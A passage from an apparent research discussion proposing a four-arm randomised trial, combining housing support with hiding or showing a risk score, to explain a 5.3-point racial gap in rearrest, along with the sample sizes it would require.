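A null result would be harder to interpret. The gap could stay at 5.3 points because housing does not contribute to it, or because the subsidy was too small to make housing conditions equal. Recording people's actual housing would help distinguish these cases. A narrower gap would not prove that unequal housing had caused the original gap, since a subsidy might help Black defendants more for other reasons, for example by making up for discrimination by employers.

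To separate the effect of context from the score-mediated effect, researchers could also randomise whether officials see the score. This produces four arms:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| No support | Gap from all other causes | Adds the score-mediated part |
| Support | Removes the part that support can change | Shows whether the two effects depend on each other |

The last cell matters because the effects may not be additive. If a high score does more harm in disadvantaged areas, as in the earlier worked example, support would also reduce the score-mediated part of the gap.

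Dane County's trial already had half of this design, because staff calculated the score in every case and hid it at random. The main obstacle to the other half is sample size. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial would need about 7,000 low-rated people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the complete disappearance of a 5.3-point gap, and about 28,000 for the same chance of detecting a reduction by half. Han and colleagues' low category has 4,541 people, and the Oklahoma experiment had 606 participants in total. A single county could probably detect whether support reduces rearrest, but a trial of its effect on the racial gap would need many counties using the same score.
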